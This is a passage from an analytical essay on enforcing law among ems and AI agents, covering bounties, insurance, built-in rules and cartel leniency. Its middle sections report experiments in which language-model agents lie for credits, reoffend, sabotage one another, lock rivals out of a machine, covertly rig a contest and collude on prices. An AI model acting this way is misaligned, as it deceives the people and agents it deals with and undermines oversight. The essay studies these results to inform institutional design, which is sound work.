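Clan liability could also fail in practice, because a member who discovers a crime has a reason to hide it. A partial remedy might be to lower the fine when an offender or insurer comes forward quickly, as Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (2019) suggests for a different system. The clan could also avoid paying by keeping its money in a separate company and claiming to have none. An enemy could kidnap one copy and force her to commit a crime, leaving the other 99,999 liable for it.

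### Groups that will sacrifice their members

Bostrom and Shulman point out that legal systems rely on individuals fearing punishment, and that members of a self-sacrificing group might not fear it. They suggest that the law might have to aim its sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created its members.

Becker's condition can apply to the group as a whole. Suppose a superorganism of lawyers exists to build a settlement on Mars, and spends the $500 from each sale of secrets on rockets. Deleting the seller would not deter the group. A large enough fine would, because even after allowing for the chance of escape, it would delay the rockets by more than the sale sped them up. Since every member cares about the settlement as much as the group does, the seller would see the whole fine as her own loss. Collective fines should therefore work better on a superorganism than on an ordinary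 clan, where each member loses only a cent.

The court would need to know what the group wanted and be able to take it away. Both would be difficult if the goal were revenge, or something the group had already achieved. If many outsiders shared the goal, as they might if it were religious, blocking it would punish them too. Bostrom and Shulman add that such a group could spread across several countries and so survive action by any one of them. Punishing creators would avoid some of these problems, but only while the creators were alive, solvent and within the court's reach.

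### Bounties and compulsory insurance

An insurer could also pay when an offender can't. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* traces this remedy to Steven Shavell's 1986 paper on judgment-proof offenders, which discussed requiring people who might cause harm to hold a minimum of assets or insurance. Hanson has designed a system of criminal enforcement for human societies around this idea.

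Everyone would first have to find a voucher, an insurer who guarantees to pay their fines up to a high limit, at least a few million dollars. In *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, Hanson explains that the contract could specify the premium, how closely the voucher watches the client, limits on the client's freedom, and any friends who share the liability. The voucher could not drop a client before the renewal date.

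The state would set a fine for each crime, which would determine how hard vouchers and clients tried to prevent it, and a bounty, which would determine how hard private hunters tried to detect it. After a crime, hunters would gather evidence at their own expense, and the first to convince a court would collect the bounty. The voucher would pay the fine and then punish the client in any way their contract allowed, such as prison or exile. Living without a voucher would be the only crime with an official punishment other than a fine.

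The state would still define crimes, and its courts would still judge each case. Hanson's main aim is to stop police officers from protecting one another. A hunter who broke the law would always have to worry that a rival would claim the bounty on them.

### One case in numbers

*Bounty Hunter Blackmail* proposes setting the fine at the harm divided by the chance of capture, plus enforcement costs. If anybody can become a hunter, competition should push the average cost of a conviction up to about the size of the bounty. The rule is then roughly:

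fine = (harm ÷ chance of capture) + bounty

The following example uses invented figures to apply this rule to the em lawyer, which Hanson does not do. Selling a client's secrets does $1,000 of harm, hunters catch one seller in five, and the bounty is $1,000. The fine is therefore $6,000, and each sale costs the voucher an average of $1,200. If one lawyer in 200 sells secrets in a given year, the voucher has to charge each lawyer $6 a year to break even. A lawyer who has $2 left after paying for hardware can't afford that.

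The voucher could offer her a cheaper contract with conditions. She must save her state every five minutes, let the voucher keep the archive, work only on registered machines, and submit to a one-hour search each month by an inspector who then forgets what she saw. Her ten most recent copies must share her liability. Suppose that under these conditions only one lawyer in 2,000 sells each year, and evidence is so easy to find that a $400 bounty is enough for hunters to catch half of all sellers.

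| | No conditions | With conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one sale | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Chance of capture | 20% | 50% |
| Bounty | $1,000 | $400 |
| Fine | $6,000 | $2,400 |
| Average fine per sale | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Lawyers who sell secrets each year | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Average fines per lawyer per year | $6.00 | $0.60 |
| Monthly searches, per year | none | $0.14 |
| Break-even premium | $6.00 | $0.74 |

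In Hanson's design, clients who give up privacy or freedom pay smaller fines because they are easier to catch. To find the right discount, he would divide the country into about a hundred regions and occasionally force a randomly chosen one onto the least private setting. Betting markets would forecast each region's crime rate with and without this change, and the ratio between the forecasts would set the discount.

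All em lawyers would need insurance, so their wage would rise by about 74 cents and employers would hire slightly fewer of them. A clan whose members were likely to offend, and so had to pay $6, would be too expensive to hire. Compulsory insurance would thus favour honest clans, roughly as Shulman expected competition to favour loyal ones, but without requiring anyone to accept deletion.

Of the 74 cents, 50 are harm from the remaining crimes. The other 24 pay for searches and hunters. For 490,000 lawyers, that is about $118,000 a year, or around 0.2% of their wages. Enforcement is cheap on these figures, but they leave out courts, rarer and more serious crimes, and the reserves a voucher would have to hold.

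The reserves might have to be very large. A car insurer can assume that its customers won't all crash at once, but somebody who found the right lie might persuade 100,000 copies of one lawyer to hand over their clients' secrets at the same time. If hunters caught half of them, the voucher would owe $120 million, more than twice what clients spend on contract law in a year, while those copies would bring in $74,000 a year in premiums. A prudent voucher would limit how many copies of any one person it covered, and the state would have to check that it did.

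### When enforcers keep the fines

Hanson's separation of the bounty from the fine departs from an older proposal. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, suggested two ways to keep enforcers honest. One was to monitor them and pay them more, so that the job was worth keeping. The other was to give them a share in the compensation that offenders pay. As Landes and Posner (1974) describe the second plan in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a private enforcer who wins a case keeps the whole fine, and one who loses pays the defendant's legal costs. This makes bribery pointless, because a hunter who can collect $6,000 through the court won't accept less from the lawyer's voucher, and the voucher won't offer more.

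Landes and Posner found that the plan would lead to too much enforcement. In the example without conditions, the fine is six times the harm because hunters catch so few sellers, and such a high fine is meant to avoid spending more on detection. A well-run public force can respond to a higher fine by searching less. But if private hunters keep the fine, each conviction is worth $6,000 to them, and more of them will join the search until the average conviction costs that much. If their efforts raised the chance of capture to 50%, they would spend an average of $3,000 on each offence, which does only $1,000 of harm.

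Hanson can avoid this result by keeping the bounty low, though he concedes in *Expand Bounty Hunting* that bounties close to the fine avoid many problems. He also suggests raising the bounty slowly after a crime, so the state pays little for easy cases and more for hard ones.

Private enforcers might also do too little. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* builds on Polinsky's (1980) argument that enforcers paid for each detection may not want to deter crime too well, since they would lose revenue. This worry applies most clearly to a monopoly. Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, also find corruption especially troublesome when a single private agency does all the enforcement.

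In *Designing Crime Bounties*, Hanson notes that several hunters competing to catch one criminal may duplicate work, pester witnesses and spoil the crime scene. He therefore considers auctioning each case to a lead hunter, but the criminal could then bribe that one person. To limit this danger, the role could expire if the hunter had not prosecuted anyone by a deadline. Betting markets could also be used to assign cases to the hunters expected to recover the most in fines, so that taking a bribe would damage a hunter's record.

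Ems would probably have less need for lead hunters, because ten hunters could each study an exact copy of an archive without damaging the original, and each could interview a fresh copy of the same witness. However, the suspect would lose privacy to all ten hunters unless they forgot whatever was irrelevant.

### Private prosecution in England

England relied on private enforcement for centuries. Landes and Posner note that Parliament, towns and private firms paid bounties for convictions, and that enforcers often received part of the fine. Friedman writes that eighteenth-century England had no police or public prosecutors in the modern sense, and that the victim usually had to bring the case and pay for it. A horse was worth between £10 and £50, but James Bailey spent more than £66 recovering a stolen one and prosecuting the thief. The court repaid him about £38.

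Koyama (2012), in *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England*, explains why a system like this could produce either too few prosecutions or too many. A victim who prosecutes a thief protects everyone else the thief might have robbed, but receives nothing for it, so victims prosecute too little. But a victim with a reputation for always prosecuting may merely drive thieves to the neighbours, which makes some prosecutions a waste for society as a whole.

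Many property owners joined associations for the prosecution of felons, which typically had between twenty and a hundred members. Each member paid into a common fund, and the association printed members' names in the local newspaper. Friedman thinks the main purpose was to make the threat of prosecution believable, since a thief who saw a name on the list knew that the money to prosecute was already there. Koyama stresses that the associations also offered members a form of insurance, which gave people a private reason to pay for deterrence that benefited others.

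The system seems to have worked better than one might expect. Homicide indictments in urban Surrey fell from 8.1 per 100,000 people in 1660–79 to 0.9 in 1780–1802, before London had a professional police force. Some of that fall may reflect changes in which killings reached court, but Friedman knows of no evidence of a change large enough to explain it. However, Koyama reports some evidence that theft increased during the Industrial Revolution. In fast-growing towns, people were less likely to know one another and more likely to leave prosecution to somebody else. London got its police in 1829, and from 1856 every county and borough had to have a force.

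An em clan would resemble a prosecution association with a very large membership. It would have a common name and a lot of money at stake, and it would expect thieves to target it repeatedly, so it would gain a lot from a reputation for prosecuting everyone who stole from it. If Koyama is right about how such reputations work, thieves would turn to small clans and to ems with no clan. Big clans might then see little reason to pay for a police force that protected everyone.

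### False accusations, blackmail and refused cover

England also offered large public rewards for convicting serious criminals. People accused others of crimes that had never happened, or talked them into real ones and then turned them in. In one case the plotters stood to gain £120. Jurors knew that witnesses hoped to share the reward and became reluctant to believe them, and the government largely abandoned the rewards in the early 1750s. Paying officers a salary did not end these schemes, since some of London's early police took part in a similar scandal in 1816.

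Hanson replies that courts should stay sceptical, and he would make hunters pay for any harm they cause. But copying would make entrapment easier. A hunter could test temptations on a stolen copy of the lawyer, then offer her the one that worked. To check for this, the court could make the same offer to a few hundred unrelated ems with clean records. If many of them accepted, the lawyer's acceptance would be stronger evidence of the hunter's skill than of her character.

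Blackmail is a problem whenever the fine is much larger than the bounty. In the example without conditions, a hunter with proof of a sale can collect $1,000 from the court, while the voucher would lose $6,000. If the voucher pays the hunter $3,500 to keep quiet, both are $2,500 better off. If every case ended this way, a sale would cost the voucher only $700 on average, which is less than the harm the sale does.

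Friedman views such deals more favorably. English victims often accepted money to drop a prosecution, and he thinks this helped the system work because it gave victims a reason to start prosecutions and made offenders pay something like a fine. There is little evidence for this. In one set of Essex cases, only 28 of 227 prosecutors failed to bring an indictment, though that count excludes anyone who settled before filing charges.

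Hanson points out that a voucher who pays one hunter can't be sure that another won't turn up with the same evidence. The hunter may also be bluffing, or come back for more money later. He would still ban most contact between hunters and vouchers when the fine is more than about three times the bounty, even though hunters could no longer warn a voucher that a client was about to commit a crime. Ems might find blackmail easier than humans do. A hunter could send a spur into a sealed machine with the only copy of the evidence. The spur would destroy the evidence and then end, so the voucher could be confident that it would never have to pay again.

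Keeping the bounty well below the fine does prevent another trick. English poachers reportedly got friends to report them before the gamekeeper could, and the friends then gave them the informer's £5. A lawyer's sister copy could claim the bounty on her in the same way. With a $1,000 bounty and a $6,000 fine, the two copies and their voucher would still lose $5,000 between them. If bounty hunters received the whole fine, the three would lose nothing overall.

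Vouchers could cheat too. A voucher that holds a client's archive and has to pay her fines has a reason to destroy the archive after she commits a crime, so destroying it would need to be a crime with its own bounty. Vouchers might also collude to overcharge, which Hanson would leave to competition law. A clan could even set up a voucher staffed by its own members, and the state would then rely on the clan to police itself.

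Some people would struggle to find a voucher. Hanson expects high-risk clients either to pay a lot or to accept very little freedom, for instance by living in a remote logging camp where the voucher reads their emails. He suggests that the state could subsidise them or offer public insurance. Ems would need this help more than humans do, because an em who can't afford the cheapest premium has to stop running. A voucher could therefore in effect end an em's life without a trial by refusing to take her as a client.

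A stolen copy would have no voucher either, but punishing her for that would mean punishing a kidnapping victim, so the penalty would have to fall on whoever was running her. Hanson's system depends on uninsured people being very rare, and he accepts strong monitoring to keep them rare. For ems, that would mean searching private computers, which would be no easier for bounty hunters than for the police.

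## Can rules be built in instead of enforced by punishment?

Punishment deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose, and many ems would have almost nothing. For some offences, a society that runs on software can instead use prevention, which stops the offence before it takes effect. A payment system that rejects transfers without the account holder's password prevents theft, while a court that fines thieves leaves theft possible and relies on the expected fine to discourage it.

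### What software can check

Software can block an offence, such as unauthorised copying, if recorded facts are enough to identify it. Suppose every licensed computer will start a copy of an em contract lawyer only if her clan has signed a permit. The computer has to check the signature and count the copies already running. If an employer has paid for 1,000 copies, the 1,001st never starts, so nobody has to detect, prove or punish an offence. Transfers of money or saved states could work the same way.

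This protects the lawyer only on computers that apply the rule. A thief running her in his basement would leave the rule out, so the police would still have to look for private hardware. But it could make the theft less profitable, because a copy without a permit couldn't sign contracts or collect payments through licensed machines.

Fraud is harder to block because the same action can be honest or criminal. If the lawyer sells a client a contract with a ruinous flaw, software can confirm that she signed it and the client paid, but not whether she knew about the flaw. Similarly, "I hope nothing happens to your archive" may be a threat or a kind wish. Abuse often depends on context too. Karnofsky's virtual environment could block a punch, but an employer who keeps an em alone for a subjective year might be tormenting her or giving her the solitude she asked for.

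*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) limits built-in rules to facts that a program can always decide. A program can establish which action somebody took, who took it and how often they had done it before, but it can't reliably establish what a message means to its reader. The paper cites theoretical work showing that no filter for forbidden meanings can be complete, partly because someone can assemble a forbidden message from permitted pieces.

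### A town whose laws nobody enforced

Nobody can test these ideas on ems, but researchers have tried them on AI agents, programs in which a language model such as Claude or Grok chooses each action. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could work, talk, vote and write laws. They could also punch, steal and set fire to buildings, although their instructions, the town's constitution and the tool descriptions all prohibited these acts. Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that reporting a crime at the town's police station had no effect.

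Some other rules were built in. For example, an agent could vote only at the town hall and could not argue its way around this. No built-in rule prevented arson, so any agent that chose to commit it could.

The team ran five towns that differed only in the models behind the agents. All ten Claude agents survived and committed no crimes. Fortune (2026) reported 183 crimes in the Grok town, where every agent was dead within four days, apparently from lack of energy rather than violence. The Gemini agents all survived despite 683 crimes, according to Gizmodo. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but all died, and three agents survived in the town that mixed models. Akkil and colleagues describe one representative run of each town and say the numbers varied between runs, so the exact counts matter less than the wide range of outcomes.

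The peaceful Claude town also had the most confirmed deception. The team could prove from the credit ledger that an agent had lied in 18 cases, nearly all of the same kind. Typically, an agent that still had credits told others it had run out and would shut down unless they sent some. Software could make that lie pointless by showing everyone each agent's balance. It would help less with claims about motives or plans, which no ledger records.

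Automatic detection of lies worked poorly. A language model flagged 28 statements in the mixed town as deceptive, but the team could confirm only 12. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of a theft or a fire, so a system that blocked or punished every flagged statement would have silenced witnesses.

### Blocking crimes and punishing them

Hyland-Wood and his co-authors, who work at CoordX, tested what would happen if somebody enforced the town's rules. Emergence AI had not released the software that ran its town, so they built a smaller version with ten agents, 39 tools and runs of two or three simulated days. Every agent used the same Grok model, which they chose as the hardest case. They did 79 runs across four studies, and registered their hypotheses and methods before each study.

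In the CoordX system, every action is a signed entry in a shared record, and the signature shows which agent acted. A separate set of rules can reject an entry, in which case the action never happens.

Their first study compared the town with and without these rules. With no enforcement, agents committed an average of 12 crimes per run. There was no meaningful difference when every action was signed but not checked. When the rules rejected every punch, theft, act of intimidation and arson attack, there were no crimes in any of the three runs, although agents made 87 attempts. One of those towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. The team also tried rules that allowed a limited number of each crime, and no run went over its limit. In one run, however, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and then turned to punching, which the rules still allowed.

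The second study made crime more profitable and added punishment. A victim or witness could report an offender, who lost points if the report was proven. In one version, the chance of proof matched how often police in New South Wales take legal action, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the other, the signed record proved every genuine report. Over five runs each, the first version had 267 crimes and the second had 260, compared with 191 in towns without enforcement. There were again no crimes under strict blocking.

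That was hardly a fair test of punishment, because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and seldom did. In the third study they could report from anywhere, and they filed about one report for every three crimes. The signed record proved 36 of 39 reports (92%), while witnesses proved 21 of 50 (42%). Towns with the record had 118 crimes, compared with 154 in towns that relied on witnesses. But the agents' instructions told them how likely proof was, so the lower crime count may be due more to that warning than to the record itself.

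Punishment rarely stopped agents from committing more crimes. Agents offended again after 49 of the 57 punishments, and seven of the other eight punishments came in the last two hours of a run. The median time before a punished agent's next crime was one game hour, so it usually offended again on its next turn. Offenders also committed crimes against agents who had reported them.

Almost all of this evidence concerns one agent, Anchor, which was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation. Anchor committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 punishments. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it had been told to create. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the towns with witnesses and 11 in the towns with the record, which is weak evidence that the certainty of proof discouraged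 them.

The punishment may also have been too small. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly estimate that intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of Influence, a score that affected its wages, and that a proven report took away 210. By Becker's rule, an agent gains on average from intimidation unless the chance of punishment is above 80 ÷ 210, or 38%. Only about 33% of crimes were reported, so agents gained on average even when proof was certain. When proof depended on witnesses, who could establish intimidation less than half the time, agents would have had to report 78% of cases to make it a loss. A selfish person who understood these odds might have offended again too.

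### When the host cheats

The first three studies relied on a single trustworthy program that checked every action and kept the only log. An ordinary central database could have done the same job. The fourth study examined what would happen if the party in charge cheated.

The team divided the ten agents among three organisations, A, B and C. In half of the runs, C hosted the whole system, checked every action and judged every complaint. In the other half, each organisation ran its own checks. An agent's action then took effect only if both of the other organisations approved it, and the accused agent's organisation had no say in whether a crime had occurred.

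C cheated according to a script, letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting the evidence and regularly accusing innocent agents from A and B of intimidation. The table gives totals for five runs of each arrangement.

| Who checked actions | Did C cheat? | Crimes | Attempts blocked | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | No | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| C alone | Yes | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
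| Every organisation | No | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Every organisation | Yes | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

When C was honest, central control worked as well as the shared record. When C cheated, one of its agents, Anchor, committed 71 crimes, and C rejected all 42 genuine complaints about them. Of the victims, 39 were in Anchor's own organisation, and 15 of the complaints came from C's own agents.

The researchers acknowledge that most of this follows directly from the design. A host with the only log can delete what it likes, and a cheat with no vote on its own case can't acquit itself. They were less sure how the agents would react, but expected victims to stop filing useless complaints or to strike back. Instead, agents in A and B filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and hardly ever tried to retaliate. Nobody proposed removing an agent that belonged to C.

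An independent replication would be valuable. Two of the authors designed the CoordX protocol, and all three designed its rule system, although they published their code and data. The agents could use only the tools they were given, so they could not attack the record, the rules or the program that ran the town. All the agents ran on one Grok model, and a town of only Grok agents may be unusual. In Emergence World, Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with one another, but in 0.4% when they lived among other models.

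The study also did not test some ways to cheat. C never tried to block its rivals' honest actions, which might be easy in a system that requires everyone's approval, and no two organisations conspired against the third.

Every organisation receives a copy of every entry in the shared record, so an em lawyer would have to keep her clients' secrets out of it or encrypt them. Strict rules may also stop useful work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure this, but they cite CaMeL, a system that builds security rules around a single agent. It completed 77% of a set of test tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no such protection.

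### Mediators, contracts and courts

Other experiments have compared ways of keeping agents honest when they trade or share resources. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats. The researchers told the models to maximise their own points, and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved.

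In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, models achieved 7% with no institution to help them and 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner. Seeing a new partner's past behaviour helped less, with results of 32% or 23% depending on how much history the players saw. A mediator that chose moves for anyone who delegated the decision raised the result to 70%. Contracts that automatically moved points between players did best, at 80%. The researchers assumed that the mediator was trustworthy and that nobody could avoid a payment.

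Contracts did much worse when agents could break them. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market where 18 agents each produced one good and needed two others. An agent could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. The experimenters added more and more agents that always cheated and measured the total benefit to the honest agents over 200 rounds.

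| Arrangement | Benefit to honest agents |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop trading partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator with rising fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Conversation only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints for a fee | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish one another | 685 |

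The mediator was free and made cheating impossible in any trade that both sides entrusted to it. Agents could still break a signed contract and pay a penalty, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Contracts also took several steps to agree on, so agents made fewer than a quarter as many trades as with conversation alone. Agents rarely used the court, which charged one point for a complaint and two more if the complaint was invalid.

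Ng and Shen conclude that prevention works better than punishment. The regulator is a partial exception, because it relied on fines and suspensions and still did slightly better than having no institution. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences may be chance. In a second experiment, they told the cheats to sabotage the market that had the mediator, and the first version of these instructions raised honest agents' benefit by 14%. They suggest that the saboteurs gave others more chances to trade, but the increase could also mean that results vary a lot between runs.

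The most damaging saboteurs lowered the benefit by 13%. They mentioned real trades but invented motives for them, such as a partner saving its best prices for someone else. The victim could check that a trade had taken place, but not why. A mediator that guarantees delivery could not prevent this kind of harm.

Punishment by other agents has had mixed results. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose each round between a group that could reward or punish its members and a group that could not. In the human experiment they copied, nearly 93% of people had joined the group with sanctions by the end, and they punished more than they rewarded. Llama-3.3-70B chose that group almost every time and contributed about as much as the humans, but it hardly ever punished. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, chose it only 28% of the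 time and mostly relied on others' contributions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a chance to punish slightly reduced contributions, and some models punished generous players more than stingy ones.

The clearest evidence that threats work on language models comes from *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which models played thousands of people with different incomes, ages and backgrounds, each with a single chance to commit a crime. Crime fell steadily as the described punishment became harsher, and reached zero once the prompt said that serious consequences were likely. This shows that the models have learned that people fear punishment. It is weaker evidence that a model following its own instructions would change its behavior after being punished.

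Wang and colleagues also simulated a company and three workers under laws that changed over time. When a new law closed one loophole, the company looked for another. When the experimenters overturned 70% of the rulings and laws that favoured workers, the workers filed about half as many lawsuits and the company filed five times as many. The CoordX agents, by contrast, kept complaining to a dishonest host, so language models don't always respond to corrupt courts the same way. Their assigned role may matter a great deal.

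A perfectly enforced rule can still be unfair, because a party can bias it without breaking it. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program in three different languages. The copies often sabotaged one another, and some ended the conflict by locking the others out of the machine. In several runs with the Mythos 5 model, the copies agreed to a performance contest instead. One copy had privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. It won, and the others gave up their assigned task.

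### What carries over to ems

Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that language-model agents don't fear punishment, may not remember it, and follow instructions instead of their own interests. An em would have a person's fears, memories and shame, so Anchor's reoffending on the next turn is weak evidence of how an ordinary em would behave. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) similarly argues that such experiments show that models can maintain norms but don't show what the models themselves have at stake. Researchers usually supply the stakes by telling the models what earns points.

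Some ems might still resemble Anchor. A fanatic may welcome punishment, and a member of a superorganism may not care what happens to her personally. Copying could also leave an ordinary em with no memory of being punished. If a court fines the lawyer on Tuesday and her employer starts a new copy from Monday's saved state, that copy has never been fined. She can read about the fine, but this might frighten her less than remembering it.

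Certain proof would allow smaller fines for ems who do respond to incentives. Based on the figures from the third CoordX study, and assuming a third of crimes are reported, the fine needed to make intimidation unprofitable would be about 240 points if proof were certain and about 500 if it depended on witnesses. Ems who spend their whole income on hardware could more easily pay the smaller fine.

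Some sanctions work even on minds that don't fear them, because they remove the ability to offend. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists loss of tools and exclusion from the network among the possible penalties for AI agents. An em who loses access to payment tools can't send fraudulent payments.

Human motives could make built-in rules harder to maintain, because ems would have both a reason and a chance to look for flaws in the software. The CoordX agents never had that chance. For $100,000 in hardware, a clan could put 1,000 copies of a security expert to work for a subjective year. The lawyers' price-fixing pact would be worth $48.9 million a year, so a clan could afford many such searches to get round a rule that blocked it. Defenders could hire experts just as cheaply, but they would have to find and repair every serious flaw before an attacker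 found one. A single flaw might work on every machine that used the rule.

The result about dishonest hosts depends much less on motive. Whoever controls the only log can erase the record of a crime, whether the victims are language models, ems or ordinary humans. Ems would probably notice sooner and might leave, strike or revolt, but only after the harm was done, and this would not restore the evidence. Separate checks by parties with different interests protect against such erasure even if the victims do nothing.

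Built-in rules protect best where one party's action affects another, as when a firm transfers money or asks a licensed machine to start a copy. In the CoordX town, even a cheating organisation could act only through a program that obeyed the shared record. The owner of a real computer would face no such limit on what they did inside it. The em lawyer's host could pause her, alter her or hold her signing key without anybody's approval. The other parties might see only that she had stopped signing entries, or was now signing whatever the host wanted.

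## Could collusion be prevented and corporations held to law?

A licensed computer can block an unauthorised copy from starting, but it can't detect whether a price was set illegally. An em contract lawyer may charge $50,000 a year if she chose that price alone, but not if she agreed on it with her competitors. The offence is agreeing on the price, which copies of one person may hardly need to do to charge the same amount.

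### Why copies need so little arranging

Suppose two em lawyers bid for a contract that costs almost nothing to draft, and the client will pay up to $10. If both ask for $10, the client tosses a coin and each earns $5 on average. Either could ask for $9 and win for certain, so strangers would undercut each other until neither earned much. But if the bidders are copies who started from the same saved state ten minutes ago, each expects the other to reason as she does. If she asks for $9, her copy probably will too, and they will average only $4.50 each. So both ask for $10 without communicating.

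Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a stricter version of this, in which AI agents can read one another's source code before they act. A program could follow the rule "ask for $10 if the other bidder's code matches mine, and undercut otherwise". Two such programs would both ask for $10, and neither owner could gain by switching to another program. Selfish bidders normally keep prices up only if they expect to deal with each other again, but these programs could do so in a single meeting. Nobody can read a brain scan the way these agents read code. Matching fingerprints of two lawyers' saved states would at least prove that they began as the same person, although this would mean less the longer they had been apart.

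An agent can be predictable without being loyal. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying produces identically motivated agents if the original's goals are non-indexical, meaning that they don't refer to whoever holds them. A copy of someone whose goal is "the clan should prosper" will want the same outcome, but a copy of someone whose goal is "I should prosper" is a potential rival. An em lawyer with $2 left after paying for hardware might well undercut her own copy to stay switched on. Members of an ordinary clan could therefore compete with each other, at least once their experiences had diverged, while members of a superorganism would not.

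According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, cartels form more easily when a few participants deal with one another repeatedly and can see each other's actions. They also need ways to catch and punish members who cheat. A group with one shared aim doesn't need this policing, because no member gains by cheating. Investigators then lose much of their usual evidence, such as secret meetings and retaliation against a firm that cut its prices.

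Separate clans would still have to police one another, but there would be few of them. Ten clans of 49,000 lawyers could maintain a price agreement if each clan controlled its own members, whereas 490,000 independent lawyers could not realistically do so.

Prices can also stay high without any agreement. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price, along with evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early to learn that undercutting would be profitable. A law that requires proof of an agreement would miss these cases too.

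### Clans in court and in politics

Large coalitions can also put pressure on the people who judge them. Hanson suggests in *Rules* that some legal rules help keep coalition politics out of court. His examples are the bans on hearsay and on statistical inferences about members of groups, and the erasing of juvenile records. Since em clans may form more effective coalitions than families do, he thinks em courts may have to try harder to shield their decisions from this pressure.

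The hearsay rule would stop a court from counting 10,000 copies as separate witnesses when they only repeat what one of them claims to have seen. The ban on group statistics would protect a member of an unpopular clan from conviction for her relatives' crimes, but it would also exclude some of the best evidence about recent copies, who tend to act alike. A court could let such evidence justify a search but not a conviction. That would protect an innocent copy from conviction, but it would lead to more searches.

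Politics would be harder to protect. Bostrom and Shulman think that institutions that rely on people coordinating poorly, such as campaign finance laws, may need revision. If the law caps donations at $100 a person, 100,000 copies who all back one candidate could together lawfully give that candidate $10 million.

Bostrom and Shulman also argue that better coordination could let corporations form cartels and block the wider cooperation needed to regulate them, or could strengthen the state enough to break cartels up. They do not predict which effect will be larger. Judging by the lawyers' pact, a cartel would probably have more money than its regulator in any single trade. The pact is worth $48.9 million a year, while a regulator with a budget of 1% of the trade's income would have $500,000. The regulator can compel people to open their records, which the cartel can't, but it also has to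 watch every other trade.

### The race to confess

Competition authorities often break cartels by turning their members against one another. Under a leniency programme, the first firm to confess escapes punishment and the rest pay fines. In a European case about truck prices, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined the other manufacturers €2.93 billion.

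Suppose two law firms have colluded to fix prices, and a regulator who suspects them has a 30% chance of proving it without help. The fine is $20 million per firm. If both confess, each has an even chance of being the first to do so. The table gives the average fines, with the first firm's fine before the second's.

| | Second firm stays silent | Second firm confesses |
|---|---|---|
| First firm stays silent | $6 million, $6 million | $20 million, $0 |
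| First firm confesses | $0, $20 million | $10 million, $10 million |

A selfish firm does better by confessing whatever its partner does. If the partner stays silent, confession cuts the firm's average fine from $6 million to nothing, and if the partner confesses, it cuts the fine from $20 million to $10 million. Both firms therefore hurry to the regulator. (The incentive is weaker if the cartel still has a profitable future. A firm that expected to earn more than $6 million from keeping it going would stay silent as long as it trusted its partner to do the same.)

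Firms that share a goal look at the total instead. Silence costs the pair $12 million and a confession costs them $20 million, so neither confesses. With n such firms, a chance p of conviction and a fine F for each firm, silence costs npF, and sending one firm to confess costs (n − 1)F. They confess only when:

p > (n − 1) ÷ n

With two firms, the regulator needs a better than 50% chance of winning without a confession. With ten, it needs a better than 90% chance, at which point a confession would add little.

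The regulator could pay for confessions as well as granting leniency. A $9 million reward would cut the pair's cost of confessing to $11 million, less than the cost of staying silent, so even perfectly loyal partners would confess. But a loyal group accepts an offer only if it leaves the group better off than silence would, so any offer it accepts makes price-fixing cheaper. The regulator saves on investigation and ends the cartel sooner, but future cartels have less to fear. If the reward exceeded the fines, a group could fix prices and report itself for profit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* warns of a related abuse in which AI agents take turns to collude and confess.

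A better approach to a group with a shared goal is to fine it as a single offender and refuse leniency to its members. The regulator would have to know who belongs to the group. Common ancestry is a clue, but selfish copies may compete with each other, and people from unrelated clans may serve the same cause.

### Public rules and automatic fines

If confessions can't be relied on, a regulator can watch the market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this with language models that each ran a firm. Two firms sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make every round. Prices fell as total output rose. The models could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and kept notes on their own plans.

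Such firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each dominates one product. The researchers calculated what two competing firms would produce, measured how much more specialised and concentrated the actual market became, and graded the result from no evidence of collusion to severe. They used three small models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, in matched and mixed pairs, and did 90 runs under each of three arrangements:

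| Arrangement | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% |
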